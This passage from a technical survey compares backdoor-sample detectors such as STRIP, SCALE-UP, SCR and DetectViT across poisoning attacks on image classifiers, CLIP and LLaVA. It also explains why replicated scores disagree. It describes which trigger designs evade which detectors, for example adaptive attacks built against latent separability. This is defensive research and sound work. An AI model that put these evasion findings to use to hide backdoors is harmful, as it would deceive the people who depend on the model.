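Output consistency is also a weaker signal at low poisoning rates. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares defences, including STRIP and TeCo, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and all of them did better at higher rates. A likely reason is that a model learns a rare trigger less firmly. SCALE-UP's results at a 0.4% rate fit this explanation, since it did worse on triggered images that failed to fool the model.

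### Blended and warped triggers

STRIP often misses blended triggers because they have no compact spot that can survive its image overlays. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, STRIP caught 14% of samples with a blended trigger, while SCAn caught 93% and SPECTRE 100%. *NCCR* (2025) reports a similar gap, with detection scores of 0.987 for Activation Clustering and 0.742 for STRIP. Both methods scored about 0.99 on the patch trigger.

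An activation detector avoids this problem because it runs the model on the unaltered image, where the trigger has its full strength.

WaNet also avoids adding foreign content, because its trigger is a warp of the whole image. In Qi and colleagues' test, STRIP caught 4.3% of the WaNet backdoor samples. Activation Clustering caught 94.8% with a false positive rate of 3.8%, and SCAn caught 87.7% with no false positives.

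However, the activation signal may depend on the layer. *FLARE* (2024) plots activations at shallow, middle and deep layers for all-to-all backdoors. With a patch trigger, backdoor and clean samples were distinct in the shallow and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. With WaNet, they were not clearly distinct at most layers.

Results conflict for sample-specific triggers that look more like patches. On the input-aware attack, Yuan and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.8% for STRIP, whereas *TED++* reports an AUROC of 0.987.

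### Clean-label poisoning

Clean-label backdoor samples lack the features of a foreign class that could set their activations apart. Narcissus is a hard case for both signals. Lin and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice as large as the others:

| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Activation Clustering | 3.6% | 21.6% |
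| STRIP | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Mask-aware SPC | 77.5% | 27.1% |
| IBD-PSC | 90.5% | 22.9% |
| TED (activations at every layer) | 90.3% | 14.0% |

STRIP flagged almost no samples, clean or triggered, so its threshold may partly explain its poor detection. Brightening and amplification worked better but wrongly flagged many clean images. TED caught about as many backdoor samples as IBD-PSC with fewer false positives, so the failure of two simple activation detectors does not rule out activations as a signal.

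Backdoor samples can sometimes be detected even when their labels are correct. The SIG attack, for example, adds a faint wave to images that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that STRIP detected 97.5% of SIG's backdoor samples and Activation Clustering detected 99.5%.

CTRL, a clean-label attack with sample-specific triggers, evades only the activation detectors. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering, Beatrix and SCAn detected none of its backdoor samples, and Spectral Signatures detected 0.4%. STRIP detected 99.8% with a false positive rate (FPR) of 9.5%, and Cognitive Distillation detected 99.4% with an FPR of 0.6%.

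Yuan and colleagues' own detector, AGPD, also caught 99.8%. It looks at how a change in the activations would affect the score of the sample's label. For a sample x with label y, it computes the gradient

g(x, y) = (1/HW) Σ_h,w ∂f_y(x) / ∂a_h,w

where f_y is the score for class y, a_h,w is the list of channel activations at one position, and H and W are the height and width of the layer's grid. AGPD then measures the angle between this gradient and that of a trusted clean image from the same class. A class with an unusually wide spread of angles is a suspected target class, and the samples farthest from the clean image are suspected backdoor samples. The result on CTRL shows that two groups can overlap in their activations and still differ in how those activations lead to the label.

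### Source-specific backdoors

The trigger of a source-specific backdoor works only on pictures from certain classes, so a detector cannot rely on it working on any picture. Qi and colleagues tested one such backdoor, TaCT, and STRIP caught 50.7% of the backdoor samples on CIFAR-10 and 35.9% on traffic signs. Among activation detectors, SPECTRE caught 100% on CIFAR-10 and none on traffic signs, and SCAn did the reverse. Backdoor and clean samples were therefore separable by their activations on both datasets, but neither method separated them reliably.

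At each layer, TED++ sorts a few clean images by how close their activations are to the input's, then records the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. For an ordinary bird image, a clean bird image should rank near the top at every layer. If a trigger makes the model label a truck image "bird", the first clean bird image might rank 20th at an early layer and first at the end.

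The nearest clean image from the predicted class can still be far away, so TED++ also sets a maximum distance at each layer, based on the spread of nearby clean images. An input beyond this distance gets the worst possible rank, which is 50 if there are five clean images for each of ten classes. TED++ learns the usual sequences of ranks across layers from the clean images and flags inputs that do not fit.

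*TED++* compares the method with three output-consistency detectors on TaCT and on SSDT, a backdoor that is both source- and sample-specific. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Dataset and attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, SSDT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.998 |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.917 |
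| Traffic signs, SSDT | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.958 |

All three output-consistency detectors performed close to chance on SSDT, but the path through the network still revealed the trigger. SSDT assumes the attacker controls training, which is a stronger threat than a poisoned dataset. SCALE-UP's 0.600 on TaCT is much closer to Hou, Feng and colleagues' result for a source-specific backdoor than to the original result.

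### Style changes and natural triggers

DFST uses a style change as its trigger, which has no fixed pattern of pixels. In Huang, Ma and colleagues' tests, this trigger weakened Activation Clustering less than it weakened STRIP.

BAAT is a related clean-label attack that uses an attribute of the image's content as the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested it against PSBD, a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how the predictions change. On CIFAR-10, PSBD caught 0.2% of the backdoor samples, while the activation-based detectors Beatrix and SPECTRE caught 89.6% and 97.0%. Both activation-based detectors did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where Beatrix caught none and SPECTRE caught 40.4%.

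Clean images can also contain a naturally occurring trigger, so its presence no longer separates poisoned samples from clean ones. There is little evidence on such triggers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) points out that an existing collection of poisoned models consists mostly of patch attacks and includes no semantic attacks, which use an ordinary feature of the scene as the trigger.

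The reflection attack in *NCCR* comes fairly close to using a naturally occurring feature as its trigger, since reflections are common in photographs taken through glass. Activation Clustering scored 0.983 against it and STRIP scored 0.685. But the attacker adds these reflections to the images. If the trigger were a feature already common in the clean data, clean images with that feature might have activations similar to those of the backdoor samples and equally stable predictions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that in this situation a defender cannot identify the attacker's samples from the data alone.

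### Do the two signals fail together?

Some attacks probably escape both signals, because both rely on a trigger that dominates the prediction. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) shows that data poisoning alone can leave the activations of clean and backdoor samples unseparated. It attributes the usual separation to a trigger so strong that it overwhelms the rest of the image. With a weaker trigger, backdoor samples would be less likely to form a separate group, and their predictions would be less likely to stay the same when another image is overlaid.

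Qi and colleagues tested two attacks, Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend, on CIFAR-10. STRIP caught less than 1% of the backdoor samples in each, and Activation Clustering and SCAn caught none. Adaptive-Patch still succeeded every time on an undefended model, so the attacker did not have to accept a weak backdoor. A trigger can evidently determine the model's output on an intact image but fail to do so after a defender disturbs the image.

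All-to-all backdoors also defeat both signals, probably because the output depends on the original class as well as the trigger. For an all-to-all patch attack, Yuan and colleagues measured true positive rates of 1.8% for STRIP, 28.8% for Activation Clustering and 0% for SCAn. SCAn has a further problem because it compares each class with the others, and in this attack every class is a target.

Qi and colleagues tested STRIP and SCAn against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs. STRIP failed in 12 of these 20 tests, with a TPR of 80% or lower, and SCAn failed in seven. Both detectors failed in six tests, compared with about 12 × 7/20 = 4.2 expected if their failures were independent.

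| Activation detector | Both fail | Only STRIP fails | Only the activation detector fails | Both succeed | Shared failures if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Activation Clustering | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6.0 |
| SCAn | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4.2 |
| SPECTRE | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3.6 |

All four detectors fail on the same tests as STRIP more often than they would if their failures were independent of STRIP's. Much of the excess comes from the four tests that use Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend. Without those tests, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering each share three failures with STRIP, exactly as many as independence predicts. SCAn shares two and SPECTRE three, compared with a predicted 1.5 for each. These counts are small, and the researchers did not choose the attacks at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

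Combining STRIP with SPECTRE would not have protected a defender against any more attacks than SPECTRE alone, because STRIP never succeeded where SPECTRE failed. It would have added false alarms, since STRIP flagged about 10% of clean images.

**Measuring dominance.** Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, inspect models rather than samples, but their method measures dominance directly. They mix the activations of two samples and find the smallest share of the second that changes the output to its label:

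RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which f((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k

RCS stands for relative competition score. The activations of samples from classes b and k are v_b and v_k, and f is the rest of the network. Suppose a triggered truck has the label "bird". If the output changes to "frog" only once the mixture reaches 65% frog, the score is 0.65, and the triggered truck is dominant.

In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the two classes examined had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44. Backdoor samples with an ordinary patch averaged 0.65. The average was 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch and 0.17 with the input-aware attack, so the predictions for these samples changed more easily than those for ordinary images. In a source-specific backdoor, images of the class that the trigger works on averaged 0.32. Each figure comes from one model, but together they help explain why overlays fail against these attacks. Zhang and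 colleagues likewise argue that altering inputs works less well because the trigger is less strongly linked to the target class.

Low dominance does not always defeat both signals. The input-aware attack had the lowest dominance score, yet in Yuan and colleagues' tests SCAn caught 99.2% of its backdoor samples, while STRIP caught 0.8%. A backdoor sample's prediction can change easily when the sample is mixed with others, even if its activations differ from those of clean samples. By contrast, CTRL's predictions survive overlays, but most detectors cannot separate its activations from those of clean samples.

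Dominance and separation are therefore different properties, although an attacker can weaken both at once. Detection also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that PSBD's output signal caught 90.4% of Adaptive-Blend samples, which made up for Beatrix's activation signal catching only 40.8%. On CIFAR-100, PSBD caught 9.6% and Beatrix 13.6%.

### SCR: subtracting what clean images explain

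Some failures of activation detectors may come from how they summarise a class rather than from a lack of separation between clean and backdoor samples. Yang and colleagues argue that statistics for a whole class make it hard to distinguish harmless variation from poisoning. A clean image can be far from the class average because it shows an unusual bird, while a backdoor sample can be close to it.

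Suppose two trusted bird images have activations (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), so their average is (2, 2, 0). A clean bird image with activations (4, 0, 0) is about 2.8 from the average, while a triggered truck image with activations (2, 2, 2) is only 2 from it. A detector that uses distance from the average therefore ranks the clean image as more suspicious. But the clean image exactly matches one of the trusted images, and no mixture of the two trusted images can produce the truck image's third activation.

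SCR applies this idea to a training set:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the activations h_i of every sample at a late layer.
2. Approximate each sample by a mixture of the trusted images in its class, choosing weights α_ij that minimise ‖h_i − Σ_j α_ij h_j‖² + λ‖α_i‖². The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and λ discourages reliance on a few images.
3. Subtract the mixture to get the residual r_i, the part that clean images do not explain.
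4. For each class, fit two groups to the residuals, one centred at zero and one centred at an unknown shift u. Flag the class if its shift is much larger than is typical for the other classes.
5. Within a flagged class, score each sample by how far its residual extends in the direction of u. Trusted images set the threshold.

The fourth step is needed because a large residual can also mean that the trusted images do not cover every kind of bird. A trigger should push many residuals in the same direction.

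Yang and colleagues tested SCR and eight other detectors on twelve attacks, eight dirty-label and four clean-label. They ran all twelve on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where three of the clean-label attacks did not reach an 80% success rate. None of the eight other detectors alters the input image. PSBD comes closest to using an output-consistency signal, but it disturbs the model instead.

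CT and AGPD appeared earlier. FLARE's detector combines activations from several layers, and SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a model trained to strengthen the backdoor's effect. In the table, BPP reduces an image's range of colours, FTrojan changes its frequencies, and COMBAT is a clean-label attack with a learned trigger. The figures are TPRs in percent, and a dash means SCAn did not identify the target class.

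| Attack on CIFAR-10 | PSBD | SCAn | Beatrix | FLARE | AGPD | CT | SPECTRE | SAM-Beatrix | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | – | 62 | 7 | 71 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Blended | 92 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| BPP | 97 | – | 98 | 2 | 97 | 0 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| FTrojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 64 | 100 |
| ISSBA | 100 | 96 | 88 | 1 | 98 | 98 | 80 | 99 | 100 |
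| Adaptive-Blend | 90 | – | 41 | 1 | 97 | 0 | 83 | 64 | 99 |
| TaCT | 98 | – | 47 | 88 | 95 | 83 | 92 | 91 | 100 |
| WaNet | 99 | 90 | 58 | 1 | 99 | 97 | 54 | 64 | 100 |
| BAAT | 0 | – | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 100 |
| COMBAT | 14 | 98 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 38 | 96 | 100 |
| Label-consistent | 96 | – | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| SIG | 3 | – | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
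| **Average TPR** | 74 | 40 | 81 | 41 | 71 | 80 | 86 | 83 | 99.7 |
| **Average FPR** | 19.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| **CIFAR-100, average TPR** | 55 | 66 | 37 | 53 | 43 | 62 | 66 | 69 | 99.9 |
| **Tiny ImageNet, average TPR** | 53 | 66 | 54 | 33 | 64 | 87 | 66 | 78 | 99.8 |

SCR caught at least 98% of backdoor samples in all 30 tests, while each baseline failed on at least one attack in every dataset. SCR also caught nearly all Adaptive-Blend and TaCT samples, so these attacks leave detectable traces in the activations even when other activation detectors miss them. On datasets without backdoor samples, SCR flagged no classes and discarded no samples.

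Further tests partly support the argument about class statistics. When Yang and colleagues replaced the individual mixtures with the average of the trusted images, the mean TPR fell to 90.5% on CIFAR-10, 77.5% on CIFAR-100 and 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. So the mixtures are essential on Tiny ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 the simpler version still beat every baseline's average, so much of SCR's advantage there must come from its other steps. Without the check on whole classes, the mean FPR rose to between 47% and 63%.

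SCR's FPR is low, but the clean images it discards can be concentrated in the target class. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, SCR flagged 2.44% of 49,500 clean images, or about 1,200. Yang and colleagues show a case where only the target class passed the check. If that held throughout the test, SCR discarded roughly a quarter of the 4,500 clean images in that class. After cleaning and retraining, accuracy on the target class averaged 93.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after removing exactly the backdoor samples. The average attack success rate was 0.5%.

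SCR also assumes a single target class, so that the other classes can serve as a normal baseline. Yang and colleagues leave backdoors with several targets to future work, and an all-to-all backdoor would leave no clean class for comparison.

SCR needs 30 trusted images per class, or 6,000 images for Tiny ImageNet, which is its greatest limitation for a defender without clean reference data. Its detection got worse with very small sets. Of the eight baselines, only FLARE and SPECTRE need no clean samples. FLARE averaged between 33% and 53% on the three datasets. SPECTRE averaged between 66% and 86%, but it was given the target class and the number of backdoor samples. SCR's results therefore show that activations can reveal attacks that evade older detectors, but not that a defender can find those attacks without clean data.

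### Attack properties and signals

The results in this table are for CIFAR-10, or Lin and colleagues' slightly unbalanced version of it. Percentages are TPRs. The scores for the reflection attack come from *NCCR*, and the other decimals are AUROCs.

| Attack property | Regularity it removes | Output-consistency signal | Activation signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low poisoning rate (Trojan patch) | A large group of backdoor samples | Survives: STRIP 100% | Depends on the detector: Activation Clustering 0%, SPECTRE 100% | Qi and colleagues |
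| Blended trigger | A compact trigger | STRIP fails: 14% | Survives: SPECTRE 100% | Qi and colleagues |
| Warped trigger (WaNet) | Foreign content | STRIP fails: 4% | Survives: Activation Clustering 95% | Qi and colleagues |
| Sample-specific trigger (input-aware) | A shared pattern | Disputed: STRIP 1% here | Survives: SCAn 99% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Clean label (Narcissus) | A mismatch between picture and label | Partly survives: STRIP 0%, SCALE-UP 61% | Depends on the detector: Activation Clustering 4%, TED 90% | Lin and colleagues |
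| Clean label and sample-specific (CTRL) | A mismatch and a shared pattern | Survives: STRIP 99.8% | Most detectors fail: SCAn 0% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Source-specific and sample-specific (SSDT) | A trigger that works on any image | Fails: STRIP 0.492 | Survives: TED++ 0.998 | *TED++* |
| Style change (DFST) | A fixed pattern of pixels | STRIP nearly fails: 0.581 | Weakened: Activation Clustering 0.805 | Huang and colleagues |
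| Natural-looking trigger (reflection) | Visibly artificial content | Weakened: STRIP 0.685 | Survives: Activation Clustering 0.983 | *NCCR* |
| Designed against latent separability (Adaptive-Blend) | A separate group and a dominant trigger | STRIP fails: 1% | Depends on the detector: SCAn 0%, SPECTRE 90% | Qi and colleagues |
| All-to-all patch | A single target class | STRIP fails: 2% | Most detectors fail: SCAn 0%, AGPD 97% | Yuan and colleagues |

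## Why do papers report different scores for the same detector?

STRIP has an AUROC of 0.469 on WaNet in one paper and 0.896 in another, although both teams used CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of the training set. The first score is no better than guessing, while the second would make STRIP a useful detector. The table compares AUROCs on CIFAR-10 from Guo et al., Hou et al. and Pal et al. A dash means the team did not report that combination.

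| Detector and attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, patch | 0.989 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| STRIP, label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.668 | 0.989 |
| STRIP, blended | – | 0.453 | 0.996 |
| STRIP, WaNet | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.896 |
| STRIP, ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.364 | – |
| SCALE-UP, patch | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| SCALE-UP, label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
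| SCALE-UP, blended | – | 0.644 | 0.503 |
| SCALE-UP, WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| SCALE-UP, ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | – |

The disagreements follow no simple pattern. Guo's and Hou's teams report SCALE-UP scores that differ by less than 0.01 for the patch, label-consistent and ISSBA attacks, but by 0.246 for WaNet. Their STRIP scores are nearly equal for WaNet but differ by 0.273 for the label-consistent attack.

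### How the experiments differed

The three teams report these settings:

| Setting | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images scored | Test images and noisy copies of them | Test images | Training images |
| Random changes to images during training | None, except for the physical patch | Flips and crops | None |
| Poisoning rate | 5–10% | 10% | 10% |
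| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Patch | 4 by 4, random pixel values | 3 by 3, black and white | 5 by 5, colour |
| WaNet's "noise mode" | Not stated | Yes | No |
| SCALE-UP calibrated with clean images | No | Yes | No |
| STRIP | Official code | Official code | 100 clean images, blended with equal weights |

The effect of each difference is mostly a matter of inference, because no team repeated another's experiment and changed one setting at a time.

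### WaNet's noise mode

In noise mode, a model learns to respond to only one exact warp. This should make the trigger easier to disrupt, which would explain why STRIP does much worse in Hou's tests than in Pal's.

Hou and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ran mask-aware SPC using Pal's published code and default settings. Its AUROC on WaNet was 0.747, compared with 0.933 in the original paper. On the patch it was 0.980, slightly above the original 0.951, so the code seems to have worked properly. Hou and colleagues suggest that noise mode caused the drop on WaNet.

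Cognitive Distillation shows a similar drop on WaNet, from the 0.957 that Huang, Ma and colleagues reported to the 0.710 that Hou and colleagues measured. Pal and colleagues note that Huang's team, like their own, left the training objective unchanged. But the poisoning rates and networks also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to noise mode alone.

Noise mode cannot explain all three sets of results, so at least one other difference must affect the scores. If Guo's team used it, their STRIP score of 0.475 makes sense, but their SCALE-UP score should have been closer to Hou's 0.672 than to 0.918. If they did not use it, their STRIP score should have been closer to Pal's 0.896.

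Calibration probably doesn't explain the different scores, since it barely changed SCALE-UP's score on WaNet in Guo and colleagues' own tests. The change was small even though they had also poisoned some other classes for the calibrated version, which they did because WaNet and ISSBA can make a model unusually sensitive to noisy images.

### Training images and augmentation

A model may memorise its training images, including the triggers and the attacker's labels. Its predictions for those images could then stay the same under an overlay that would disrupt the same trigger on a new image. This may be why STRIP scored higher in Pal's tests than in Guo's on all four attacks that both teams used. Leaving out WaNet, the largest difference was on TUAP, where STRIP scored 0.986 in Pal's tests and 0.671 in Guo's.

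Other results give this explanation mixed support. Huang, Ma and colleagues also scored training images, and STRIP averaged about 0.85 on both the blended trigger and WaNet, fairly close to Pal's averages. Qi and colleagues searched training sets too, but STRIP missed most of their blended and WaNet samples. They used lower poisoning rates, so the model may have learned the trigger less strongly.

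Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on WaNet and found an AUROC of 0.984 for test images and 0.998 for training images. Scores so close to 1 leave little room for a difference, so we can infer little about STRIP from them.

Augmentation, which randomly changes images during training, could also affect the scores. Random crops and flips move a corner patch around or cut it off, which may weaken the model's link between the patch and the target class. This would fit STRIP's results on the label-consistent attack, where it scored 0.668 with augmentation and 0.941 and 0.989 without it. Pal and colleagues left augmentation out because it can lower the attack success rate.

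STRIP scored 0.453 on the blended trigger in Hou's tests and 0.996 in Pal's. The two teams differed in both augmentation and the images they scored. Their results cannot show which of these mattered more, or whether a difference between the triggers caused the gap.

The trigger's appearance may also have affected SCALE-UP, though colour alone is not a convincing explanation. In Pal's tests on the patch, plain SPC detected 56.9% of the backdoor samples at a threshold of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 29.6 percentage points over three runs. Pal's patch was in colour, and brightening changes colours more than it changes pure black and white. But SCALE-UP scored 0.971 on Guo's patch, which had random pixel values.

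### Differences that explain less

Hou and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 2% to 10%. On WaNet, STRIP's AUROC stayed between 0.466 and 0.493, and SCALE-UP's between 0.672 and 0.766. Both ranges are well below the highest score in the other papers.

Guo and colleagues added slightly noisy copies of both clean and triggered images to their test set, so that a detector could not score well just by fitting the original images. The noise would probably make WaNet harder to detect if it disrupted some of the warps, but their SCALE-UP score on WaNet is the highest of the three.

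**Number of multipliers.** Pal's team used 11 multipliers, more than the five in Guo's example. Guo's team found that more multipliers improved detection on Tiny ImageNet, so this difference should have raised Pal's scores.

STRIP uses class probabilities and SCALE-UP uses labels in all three papers, so the type of output a detector uses cannot explain why its scores differ between papers. It does affect comparisons between detectors. Hou and colleagues built a version of IBD-PSC that uses only labels. For the patch attack, its false positive rate on clean images outside the target class was 9.76%, compared with 1.88% for the original version.

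**Effort spent on baselines.** Researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, but this is a weak explanation for the overall pattern. SCALE-UP and mask-aware SPC both have their best WaNet scores in the papers that introduced them. However, Hou's results for SCALE-UP match the original ones on several other attacks, and Pal's team reported that STRIP beat their own method on most attacks.

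**Chance** may explain some of the differences. Over three runs on WaNet, however, Pal and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.015 for STRIP and 0.021 for SCALE-UP, far too small to explain the gaps between papers. Other results look less stable. In Hou's tests, STRIP's AUROC on the patch rose from 0.769 at a poisoning rate of 8% to 0.931 at 10%, while on BATT it fell from 0.808 to 0.449. Because there is no consistent trend across rates, these jumps probably reflect differences between individual trained models.

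### Errors in the tables

Some apparent disagreements come from arithmetic errors. For example, *IBD-PSC* reports an incorrect average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP. The error appears in the copy with the ICML 2024 proceedings notice. The averages for the other three detectors are within 0.02 of the correct values.

On the five attacks that appear in both papers, the calibrated version of SCALE-UP averages 0.953 in Guo's tests and 0.898 in Hou's. Almost all of this difference comes from WaNet, without which the averages are 0.960 and 0.954. Comparing 0.731 with Guo's average of 0.933 would therefore wrongly suggest that SCALE-UP had failed to replicate.

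Another table in *IBD-PSC* lists an AUROC of 0.936, a TPR of 79.1% and an FPR of 86.4% for IBD-PSC against WaNet at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. These figures can't all be correct, because a detector with that TPR and FPR can have an AUROC of at most 0.864 × 0.791 + 0.136, or about 0.82.

### A review of 183 papers

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 evaluated backdoor defences. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences on security and AI. STRIP was the second most common baseline in those papers, so uncertainty about its performance affects many comparisons besides these three.

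They found that about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and only about 5% reported running time. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. The five most common attacks in the tests all dated from 2021 or earlier, and clean-label attacks were rare.

Abad and colleagues report that about 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet set with 1,000 classes. At one point they write that the 73% used only the two simpler sets, which is a much stronger claim. It is unclear from their main text which version is right.

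They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four types of network and five attacks. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift combined a low attack success rate with high accuracy. Many other defences left the backdoor working, destroyed the model's accuracy or did not finish in time.

Their tests included one detector based on output consistency, SCALE-UP, and one based on internal activations, Spectral Signatures. The table shows the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 after each defence.

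| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |

Neither detector gave much protection, and at poisoning rates of 1% and 5% their results were almost the same. But this is a poor test of the two signals, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. An attacker who relabels 1% of the dataset therefore adds as many backdoor samples to the target class as it has clean images. Spectral Signatures assumes that backdoor samples are a minority within the class, and at 5% they would outnumber the clean images by about five to one.

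Abad and colleagues also ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate some methods. Attack success after filtering also depends on the threshold, so these results do not contradict a high AUROC from another paper.

Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on CIFAR-100 against a patch attack at a rate of 0.5%. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them, so a single run could make one of those defences look much better or worse than it usually is.

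### What a fair comparison would fix in advance

To compare output consistency with activations, researchers could start by running every detector on the same saved models, which would hold the trigger, the augmentation and WaNet's noise mode constant. They would also need to report results separately for training images and new images, since a detector may behave differently on images the model has memorised.

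The mix of clean and triggered images matters more for activation detectors that score samples as a group, such as Spectral Signatures, than for STRIP. A fair test would therefore specify both the overall poisoning rate and the share of backdoor samples within the target class, and try several values of each.

A comparison should give each detector the same information, because a method that receives 100 clean images, the name of the target class or the true number of backdoor samples has an advantage over one that receives none of these. For a defender without clean data, the main comparison should give every detector only the suspect dataset and the same access to the model. Researchers could then add clean images in fixed amounts to measure how much each method improves.

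A detector's score also depends on which triggered images are counted. When Hou and colleagues tested WaNet at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only 3.9% of triggered test images reached the target class, and they removed the rest before scoring the detectors. Guo and colleagues reported both groups at low poisoning rates, which lets readers see how much this choice affects the score.

Researchers should choose layers, multipliers and thresholds using attacks that do not appear in the final test, and put equal effort into tuning every method. They could then report each detector's true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and the share of images it flags at its own threshold in a dataset without backdoor samples. Abad and colleagues recommend repeating each experiment and reporting the average and spread. They also propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers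 would not have to rerun STRIP under slightly different conditions for each new paper.

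## Do the signals carry over to image-text models and language models?

Most of the detectors above rely on a fixed list of classes. Image-text models and language models often produce free text, so there are no labels to compare or classes to examine one at a time. Developers often build on pretrained encoders, and when they train their own, they may use millions of captioned images from the web, too many for anyone to inspect.

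A trigger can still dominate the output of an image-text model or a language model, so both signals could in principle carry over. But the defender needs a substitute for the class label or the class average.

### Attention heads in vision transformers

A vision transformer adds an extra element, the CLS token, to the patches of an image, and this token ends up summarising the whole image. At each layer, several attention heads compute how much weight the CLS token gives to each patch. On a clean image, the heads usually concentrate this weight on different areas, but to a similar degree.

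*DetectViT* describes two ways in which a trigger disturbs this pattern. A compact patch draws nearly all heads to the same place. A faint trigger spread over the image affects them unevenly, so some heads spread their attention over most of the image while others concentrate on a few patches. The detector has one score for each effect:

S_cons = the highest value, over all layers, of the average of cos(a_h, a_h′) over pairs of heads

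S_var = the highest value, over all layers, of the variance of E_h between heads, where E_h = −Σ_i a_h,i log a_h,i

Here a_h lists the share of attention that head h gives to each patch, and E_h is the entropy of that list. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for two identical lists.

Suppose an image has three patches, and two heads divide their attention as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Their similarity is about 0.26. If a trigger in the middle patch changes both to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the similarity rises to 1. For the second score, suppose four heads each spread their attention evenly over 50 patches. Their entropies are equal, so the variance of the entropies is 0. If two heads instead spread their attention evenly over 196 patches and the other two over four, the entropies are about 5.3 and 1.4, and the variance is 3.8.

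The defender computes both scores on 64 to 128 images from any public collection, assuming they are clean. An input is suspicious if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for those images.

The table gives the TPR and FPR of six detectors on four attacks. BadViT attacks image classifiers using one patch as the trigger, and TrojViT does so using several. BadCLIP backdoors CLIP with a patch trigger. BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole image to make LLaVA-1.5 write false captions. The detectors that compare labels have no result for BadVision because the model outputs captions instead of labels.

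| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0% / 61.9% | 55.0% / 51.8% | 99.2% / 39.5% | – |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7% / 30.7% | 85.0% / 42.0% | 91.8% / 65.0% | – |
| PatchProcessing | 90.6% / 18.4% | 87.6% / 21.4% | 87.0% / 26.8% | – |
| DeDe | 64.0% / 23.3% | 50.2% / 25.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 7.0% / 29.7% |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.8% / 9.7% | 5.0% / 10.8% | 93.2% / 16.9% | 96.0% / 16.0% |
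| DetectViT | 100% / 1.6% | 90.8% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.2% | 96.0% / 3.0% |

The three detectors that compare labels often catch most backdoor samples, but they also flag between 18% and 65% of clean images.

TrojViT puts its backdoor in the classification head, the layer after the encoder, which embedding-based detectors do not examine. BackdoorIDS caught 5% of the triggered images and flagged 10.8% of the clean ones, so it did worse than random flagging. *DetectViT* attributes this to the embeddings looking normal, which is probably only part of the explanation. If the head receives only the embedding, it can respond to the trigger only if the trigger changes the embedding. The change is probably one that neither DeDe's reconstructions nor BackdoorIDS's masking reveals.

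DetectViT caught 90.8% of these images even though the attack leaves the encoder unchanged. The trigger patches must attract attention by themselves, so in this case the detector responds to an unusual input.

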